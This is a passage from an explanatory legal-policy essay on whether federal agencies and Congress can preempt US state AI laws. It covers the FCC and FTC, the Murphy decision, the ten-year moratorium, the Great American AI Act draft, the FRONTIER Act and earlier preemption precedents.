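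The instruction on other grants could reach further. Trump asked every agency to consider giving discretionary grants only to states without conflicting AI laws, or to states that sign a binding promise not to enforce theirs while the grant lasts. Under a three-year grant, such a promise would amount to a three-year moratorium by contract. Each condition would have to be consistent with the statute that authorizes the grant. As of mid-June, the Associated Press had found no sign that the White House had withheld money from any state.

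### Why the FCC probably can't set a national standard

The FCC, which regulates communications, could override Oklahoma's ban on wine commercials because it already had rules for cable companies, under a statute that courts had read as covering those companies. It has no rules on AI models that a state law could conflict with, and no statute clearly lets it write any.

The leading case on when federal agencies can preempt state law is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had tried to dictate how states calculated depreciation on telephone equipment when they set local phone rates. The Supreme Court ruled for the states because Congress had left local service to them. It held that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone to preempt state law, until Congress gives it that power.

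The FCC faced the same limit over net neutrality. In 2018 it repealed its own rules and barred states from adopting replacements. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) but struck down the blanket ban on state rules. The FCC had justified the repeal by putting broadband in a legal category that it had little power to regulate, and the court held that without that power it couldn't preempt state rules. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning in refusing to block California's net-neutrality law.

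These rulings are a problem for a president who wants a light national standard. Unless Congress has given an agency authority over a business, the agency can't block state rules by deciding that the business should have few or none. The FCC might argue that it has authority over AI models because people reach them over communications networks, but that argument would also cover online wine shops. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit stopped the FCC from regulating what television sets do with a programme after receiving it, because the agency's authority covered only the transmission. Safety testing of an AI model is even further removed from transmission. Since 2024, judges have also had to decide for themselves what a statute means, so they would not defer to the FCC's view of its own authority.

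### The FTC's argument about deception

The FTC has a stronger legal basis, because Section 5 of its founding act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in nearly every kind of business, including AI. In July 2026 it voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement on AI accuracy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies lead people to expect answers that aim to be accurate, so a company that secretly steers its model towards an ideological goal deceives its customers. Ordinary mistakes by the model don't count as deception. On this reasoning, a state law that requires secret steering requires something federal law forbids. In a press release, FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI Act and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

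This is a conflict preemption argument, and its weak point is whether a conflict exists. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a state's discrimination law leads it to adjust the rankings. If it advertises the rankings as a pure measure of merit, the FTC could call that deceptive. But the company could comply with both state and federal law by telling employers about the adjustment every time they use the software. The FTC accepts repeated, conspicuous disclosure as a way to comply, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might fall back on obstacle preemption and argue that state laws push companies into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That is possible, but judges would have to accept a very broad view of Section 5's purpose.

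Critics had objected before the proposal appeared. In March, *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), from the technology think tank TechFreedom, pointed out that Section 5 "preempts no state law" by its own terms. Courts have long let states police deceptive business practices alongside the FTC, unless state and federal law conflict. A policy statement is also weaker than the cable rules that overrode Oklahoma's law, because it only announces how an agency intends to enforce the law. The FTC can write binding rules against deception, which could override conflicting state laws, but writing them takes years.

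The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in comments on the proposal that the FTC would be judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment (EFF, 2026). This argument resembles xAI's complaint against Colorado. If a state may not dictate what Grok says about race, it is hard to see why a federal agency may. EFF also warned that the proposal's vague terms would let officials informally pressure AI companies.

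Colorado is now an odd target, because in May its legislators repealed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The FTC objects that the new law may still make a developer liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate. Frontier safety laws are even odder targets, since publishing a safety framework does not require a company to change any of its model's answers. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comments until 31 July, and the agency does not seem to have issued a final version.

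### The subjects left to states

The White House published its framework for Congress on 20 March, according to the law firm Proskauer. Trump had barred the framework from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, computing and data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. His advisers could add other subjects to this list.

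These limits apply only to the order's recommendation to Congress. The order's text does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or the Commerce Department from listing one. The White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but it can reverse that position. Frontier safety laws are not on the protected list.

### What happened in the state capitals

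The order may have mattered more as a warning than as a legal instrument, though that is hard to measure. Axios reported in April that the White House was calling state legislators and intervening in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. This is good evidence of pressure, but Axios did not name the bills or say which ones legislators changed as a result.

After the order, Colorado replaced its AI Act, which Trump had singled out, with a milder law, and New York cut the fines in its RAISE Act. But Colorado's officials had wanted a milder law for months before Trump signed the order, and technology companies had lobbied for the change in New York. The order may have helped the people who already wanted these changes, but nobody has shown that either state would have kept the tougher version without it. The Associated Press also described a wider retreat from sweeping AI bills towards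 narrower ones, and traced it to governors who found the earlier bills too onerous. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 more than a year before the order.

There is better evidence that states were not deterred. By June, legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, and Republicans had sponsored some of them, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit. Illinois passed its audit requirement almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." In early December, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announced a survey by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that found interest in AI regulation in both parties. The association represents technology companies, which have a reason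 to stress how many state laws there are, but its account agrees with Gluck's.

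## Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws

Congress had been considering preemption of state AI laws for months before Trump signed his order. Republicans first proposed preemption with no federal rules to replace the state ones. Most later proposals offered federal regulation in exchange, and the offers grew more generous during 2026, but none had become law by early December.

### The ten-year moratorium

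In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to their budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The budget bill was attractive because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need sixty votes to end debate. The House passed it 215–214 on 22 May, but the vote is poor evidence of members' views on AI because the bill was a large package of taxes and spending.

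The moratorium exempted some general laws, but its opponents thought the conditions for exemption were impossible to meet. A paper published in 2025 by the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, supported the moratorium, criticized the exemption for laws "imposed in the same manner" on technology that "provides comparable functions" to AI. AI usually replaces a person, so there may be no comparable technology. For example, a ban on age discrimination in hiring applies to human recruiters, who are not a technology. The paper's conclusion that the clause exempted no laws goes too far, because employers ranked applicants with older software long before they used AI. Still, a company accused of discrimination could have argued in every case that no comparable technology existed.

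Senate rules keep provisions with no effect on the budget out of budget bills, so Cruz made the ban a condition for receiving new broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once the deal collapsed. But it does show that almost no senator wanted to be on record defending a ban that put nothing in place of the state laws.

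### Why a bare moratorium is legally exposed

The House version also had a constitutional problem under *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), in which seven justices held that Congress may not tell state legislators which laws they can pass. The case concerned a 1992 federal statute that barred most states from authorising sports betting but did not make such betting a federal crime. New Jersey later repealed its own ban for casinos and racetracks, and the sports leagues sued. Justice Samuel Alito compared the statute to posting federal officers in state legislatures to stop votes that Congress disliked.

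The leagues had argued that the statute was ordinary preemption, but the Supreme Court said a preemption law has to regulate private people or firms, by restricting them or giving them rights. A law's effect matters more than its wording, so the 1978 airline law counts as preemption even though it is phrased as an order to the states. It gave airlines a right to choose their fares and routes without state interference.

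Defenders of a moratorium would rely on the airline law and could argue that a ban on state enforcement gives AI companies a federal right to build and sell their products free of state rules. But the moratorium lacked the federal scheme that Fu and Phillips-Robins think the Court requires, whereas airlines still had federal regulators after 1978. No court has decided whether a right to be free of state rules is enough on its own, so a moratorium without such a scheme might survive, but a state would have a serious case against it. The state would have little basis for that challenge if Congress told developers what to do and barred states from adding requirements.

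*Murphy* would not have applied to Cruz's broadband condition, because a state could have refused the money. The condition would still have had to pass the tests for funding conditions described in the previous section. It would have had a stronger legal basis than the condition in Trump's order, because Congress itself would have written it.

### The defence bill and the White House framework

In November 2025, Republicans again looked for a bill to carry language against the enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The final version left preemption out, so neither chamber voted on the proposal, and Trump signed his order a few days later.

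The White House framework of March 2026 made recommendations but included no bill. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a minimally burdensome national standard, while preserving some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. "Undue burdens" would be a troublesome statutory test because judges would have to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits, which several justices in the California pork case said they could not do. Developers would get little certainty until the courts had ruled on state laws one by one.

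### One incident under a floor, a ceiling and a moratorium

The choice between a floor, a ceiling and a moratorium is easiest to see with a single deadline. Take again the developer that learns of a serious incident at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, with 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. Suppose that Congress has also passed a law requiring a report to a federal agency within seven days. (The seven days are invented.)

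| Federal law | Report due to New York | Report due to California | Report due to the federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 March | 16 March | None |
| Seven-day floor | 4 March | 16 March | 8 March |
| Seven-day ceiling | Deadline unenforceable | 16 March | 8 March |
| Moratorium | None | None | None |

Under a federal floor, New York's stricter deadline still applies. California's deadline is looser than the federal one, so it no longer matters much, because the company must report to the federal agency eight days earlier. A careful company would send the same report to the federal agency and both states on 4 March.

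Under the federal ceiling, New York may not require a report sooner than the federal agency does. California's deadline could survive because it is less strict, but Congress often writes ceilings that bar any different state requirement. That wording would preempt both state deadlines, and the company would file one report on 8 March. It would avoid some copying and have four more days to file.

Press coverage often calls both the federal ceiling and the moratorium "preemption," although they would affect incident reporting differently. Officials would learn of an incident under the ceiling, but might never hear of it under the moratorium because the AI developer would not have to tell any government.

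### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members of each party joined them. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have applied general laws and regulated how people use AI.

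In return, the draft offered federal versions of the state safety laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that its definitions largely matched theirs. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, they would have had 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These are California's deadlines, the most lenient of the three states', and they would have replaced the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.

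The draft's audit rules were stricter than any state's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would have issued licences to auditors, who would have judged whether a developer's precautions were adequate. Illinois auditors mostly check whether a company has kept the promises in its own framework. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, published by the legal website Lawfare, argues that the Illinois system will weaken over time because developers choose and pay their auditors, who will compete to cause them the least trouble. Developers would also have chosen their auditors under the draft, but the federal body could have set rules on conflicts of interest and revoked licences.

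OpenAI had asked for something similar two days earlier. It proposed what it called "reverse federalism" in a blueprint for federal regulation, under which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". On 16 June more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress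 to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

People also disagreed about which laws the draft would displace. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the frontier laws. But Trahan's office had published a document listing the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the draft would "federalize", and Roll Call found nothing in the text that distinguished federalizing a law from preempting it. The office also expected the draft to preempt AB 2013, the California training-data law that xAI is challenging in court.

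### Where development ends and use begins

The draft's sponsors hoped to let states regulate the use of AI and the federal government regulate its development. The line between use and development is hard to draw, and a company fined under a state law would have good reason to dispute where it falls.

The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model (adjusting it with further training), and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. A state might fine companies whose chatbots give suicidal adults instructions for killing themselves. Such a law would be worded as a rule about a product in use, but a company could comply either by filtering each answer before the user sees it or by training the model to refuse.

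The state would say that a filter is enough to comply, so its law regulates use. The company might answer that filters miss too many cases and that only further training works, so the law regulates development. To win on that argument, the company would have to prove that its own filters were bad. A judge would have to decide using engineering evidence, and the right answer could change as filters improve.

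Judges would probably look past the wording of the state law. Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". It is narrower than "related to", the phrase that preempted Maine's tobacco law, but broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on junk email, which preempts only state laws that name the forbidden subject. Bullock's best precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of certain pork, and federal law barred states from adding their own rules for running slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", reasoning that otherwise any state could regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of their meat.

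California's later ban on pork from pigs kept in small pens survived in *Ross*, but the industry relied there on the Commerce Clause, not on a federal preemption clause. A state AI law that is safe from a Commerce Clause challenge today could therefore still be preempted by a clause like the one in the June draft.

Bullock thinks that, on this reading, the draft would almost certainly have preempted a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, as well as Colorado's new law on automated decisions. It might also have preempted child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's, if companies could obey them only by changing how they train their models. The draft had no child safety rules to replace them. Its preemption clause covered every AI model, but its federal duties covered only frontier models. For other models, it would have worked like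 a moratorium, and a state could have cited *Murphy* to challenge that part.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors took seven weeks of comments and then introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its preemption clause, in the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

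- disclosures about catastrophic risks,
- outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and
- incident reports.

The clause would not preempt general laws, rules for businesses that only use AI, laws protecting minors, or rules on states' own purchases of AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its section-by-section summary, identifies the clause's targets as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

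This is much narrower than the June clause. AB 2013 and Colorado's law would probably survive, because neither is about catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive too, because they govern how a company treats its staff. Those protections matter because the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, a gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised.

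The narrow clause would stop a state from requiring a developer to publish its safety tests, but it would not clearly stop the state from banning the release of a model that fails them or capping the computing power a developer uses. New York's legislators are considering something like the cap. The clause may therefore preempt only the lighter state rules, even if its sponsors wanted to spare companies the heaviest ones. A developer could still argue that a ban or cap was an obstacle to the federal scheme, and I expect courts would decide the case on that argument.

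Three phrases in the clause would probably cause disputes. "New" might protect existing state laws, although the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" the obligations and its summary names existing statutes. "Substantive" might let New York keep requiring copies of reports that developers have already sent to the federal government. The incident-reporting area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not require incidents to be catastrophic, so a state law requiring chatbot companies to report suicides among adult users could be preempted. The state could reply that the paragraph's heading refers to frontier AI.

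In exchange, the federal rules are tougher than the June draft's. The summary describes tiers based on both revenue and spending. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years is a large developer and must have an annual independent audit. The states' threshold is $500 million in revenue, so a heavily funded newcomer with $100 million in revenue could be a large developer under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed assessor to judge whether the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk.

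Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean up to ten years in prison. This procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might want that limit because the administration had used export controls in June to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone.

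States would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules.

The changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, cited the bill's narrower preemption and stronger audits in another statement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill an improvement but still objected to the preemption clause.

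Two features of the clause deserve more criticism than they have received. It has no end date, whereas the June version would have expired after three years. It also protects anyone who builds an AI model, though the federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's legislators had accepted that smaller models might one day be dangerous enough to need a law. Under the FRONTIER Act, states could not require safety disclosures, audits or incident reports from the companies that make these smaller models, and the federal government would not require them either. The bill lets officials raise its thresholds, which would widen this gap.

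### The Senate draft and the November proposals

In September, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill that went further on federal power. It would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026) describes these terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relying on a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The negotiators had not published any text, so it was unclear how broad the override would be. They were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

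By the last week of September, Congress seemed unlikely to do anything significant about AI before the elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

In November, revised proposals and an outline for a SAFE AI Act took the opposite approach to state law. They would set a federal floor, leaving stricter state rules in place. In the example above, New York would keep its 72 hours. A floor would meet most of the state legislators' objections, but it would give developers much less of what they wanted, because they would have a new federal regulator as well as the existing state ones.

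### How Congress treated earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins studied how Congress had handled earlier technologies and found three main reasons for preemption: to stop conflicting state laws from splitting a national industry, to restrain a single state that was setting policy for everyone, and to use federal expertise.

In the late 1980s, many states were considering food labelling bills that could conflict, and food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. State officials feared weak federal rules. Congress wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change, which won the support of the first Bush administration. The FRONTIER Act divides power between the federal government and the states in much the same way.

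Carmakers opposed California's limits on exhaust fumes in the early 1960s and, once the limits had passed, argued that California was a special case. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own limits, the carmakers asked for a national standard. Congress authorised federal rules in 1965 and preempted state rules in 1967, but let California apply for a waiver to keep stricter ones, and the industry adapted to the two standards. None of the AI bills whose text is public offers California a similar waiver, though the state passed the first frontier AI law and the largest developers are based there.

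Congress was restraining one state when it set a labeling standard for genetically modified food. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a far weaker federal standard that displaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress did not act only because Vermont was alone. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk, many people thought the labels would confuse buyers, and about half the states had similar proposals pending.

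The AI proposals fit most of the paper's lessons about preemption. Congress does not usually preempt state law without a federal replacement, and the moratorium had none. Major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan, as the two House bills are. Preemption is most likely after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched, and Obernolte and Trahan published their draft just as Illinois was becoming the third state with a frontier AI law. The paper also suggested, in September 2025, that Congress begin with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower safeguards for developers of general-purpose models. The FRONTIER Act covers transparency and incident reporting but not whistleblower safeguards.

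The lesson about outlier states applies less well to AI. Colorado was the closest parallel to Vermont, but its own legislators repealed its law. Illinois is now the only state that requires audits, but the House bills would require them nationwide, whereas Congress weakened Vermont's labeling requirements.

State AI laws also conflict less than the state rules that food companies and carmakers feared, which they could not have met with one product. A frontier developer can meet all three state laws with one framework and one early report, so it has less reason to accept a strict federal law in return for uniformity. OpenAI has said that it would accept such a law, but it is harder to tell how many of its rivals fear state regulation enough to do the same.

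The study mainly covers technologies on which Congress did act, so its cases can show what successful preemption looks like but not how often attempts fail. It partly acknowledges this limitation. Congress has not written a national dealer franchise law, even though the fifty states have different ones.

### Uniform rules or state experiments

The economic case for uniform rules is stronger for building AI models than for most things states regulate. Training a model costs a lot, but serving one more customer costs little, and a company sells nearly the same model in every state. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that a single set of rules suits that kind of market. A mortgage lender's use of AI is different, because states already regulate mortgages and know their local markets. Most state AI laws regulate uses of AI like this one, not the building of models. Forty-one states passed 107 AI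 laws in 2024, and most were narrow, such as bans on sexual images made with AI or rules on political advertising.

Bullock supports federal rules mainly because the federal government will have to respond if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, and a capable regulator takes years to build. State laws can also be easy to satisfy on paper. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in brief and general terms. The federal bills would let officials set minimum requirements for such documents.

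One argument for state experiments is that they have already given Congress laws to draw on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. It described the modest laws as a possible model for Congress. SB 53 would not exist if the moratorium had passed in 2025, and Bullock notes that parts of the June draft copied that law almost word for word.

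The state laws are limited as experiments because legislators in New York and Illinois copied California's text, so the three states are not testing very different ideas. Catastrophic incidents are also too rare for anyone to compare the states' results. The states can still test whether 72 hours is long enough to write a useful report and whether there are enough independent auditors. Illinois would provide the first real evidence about audits from 2028, but the FRONTIER Act could end that trial before the first audit.

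The objection to a ceiling that I find most persuasive is that it would be hard to update. Models are improving quickly, and states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A ceiling with no end date would fix the rules at what Congress could agree on in 2026 until Congress passed another law. Bullock supported the federal half of the June draft but judged the whole net-negative, partly for this reason, even with a three-year limit. A narrow preemption clause that expired would keep most of the benefit of uniform rules and force Congress to revisit them.

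### After the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to Smith's Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Axios reported in June that if Democrats won the House, their AI framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan bill as the main proposal. That would favour the Democratic commission that rejected the June draft.

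Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Cato Institute, 2026), Londono hopes that the threat of a veto will lead to light regulation, but it could just as easily lead to none. Trump wants state laws preempted, and many Democrats want strict rules for developers, so each side has something to trade. But a federal floor would give Trump little reason to sign, and a ceiling would divide the Democrats. Advocates for state laws can wait. EPIC, the privacy group that defended state policymaking in 2025, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

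The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unless both chambers pass it first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect.
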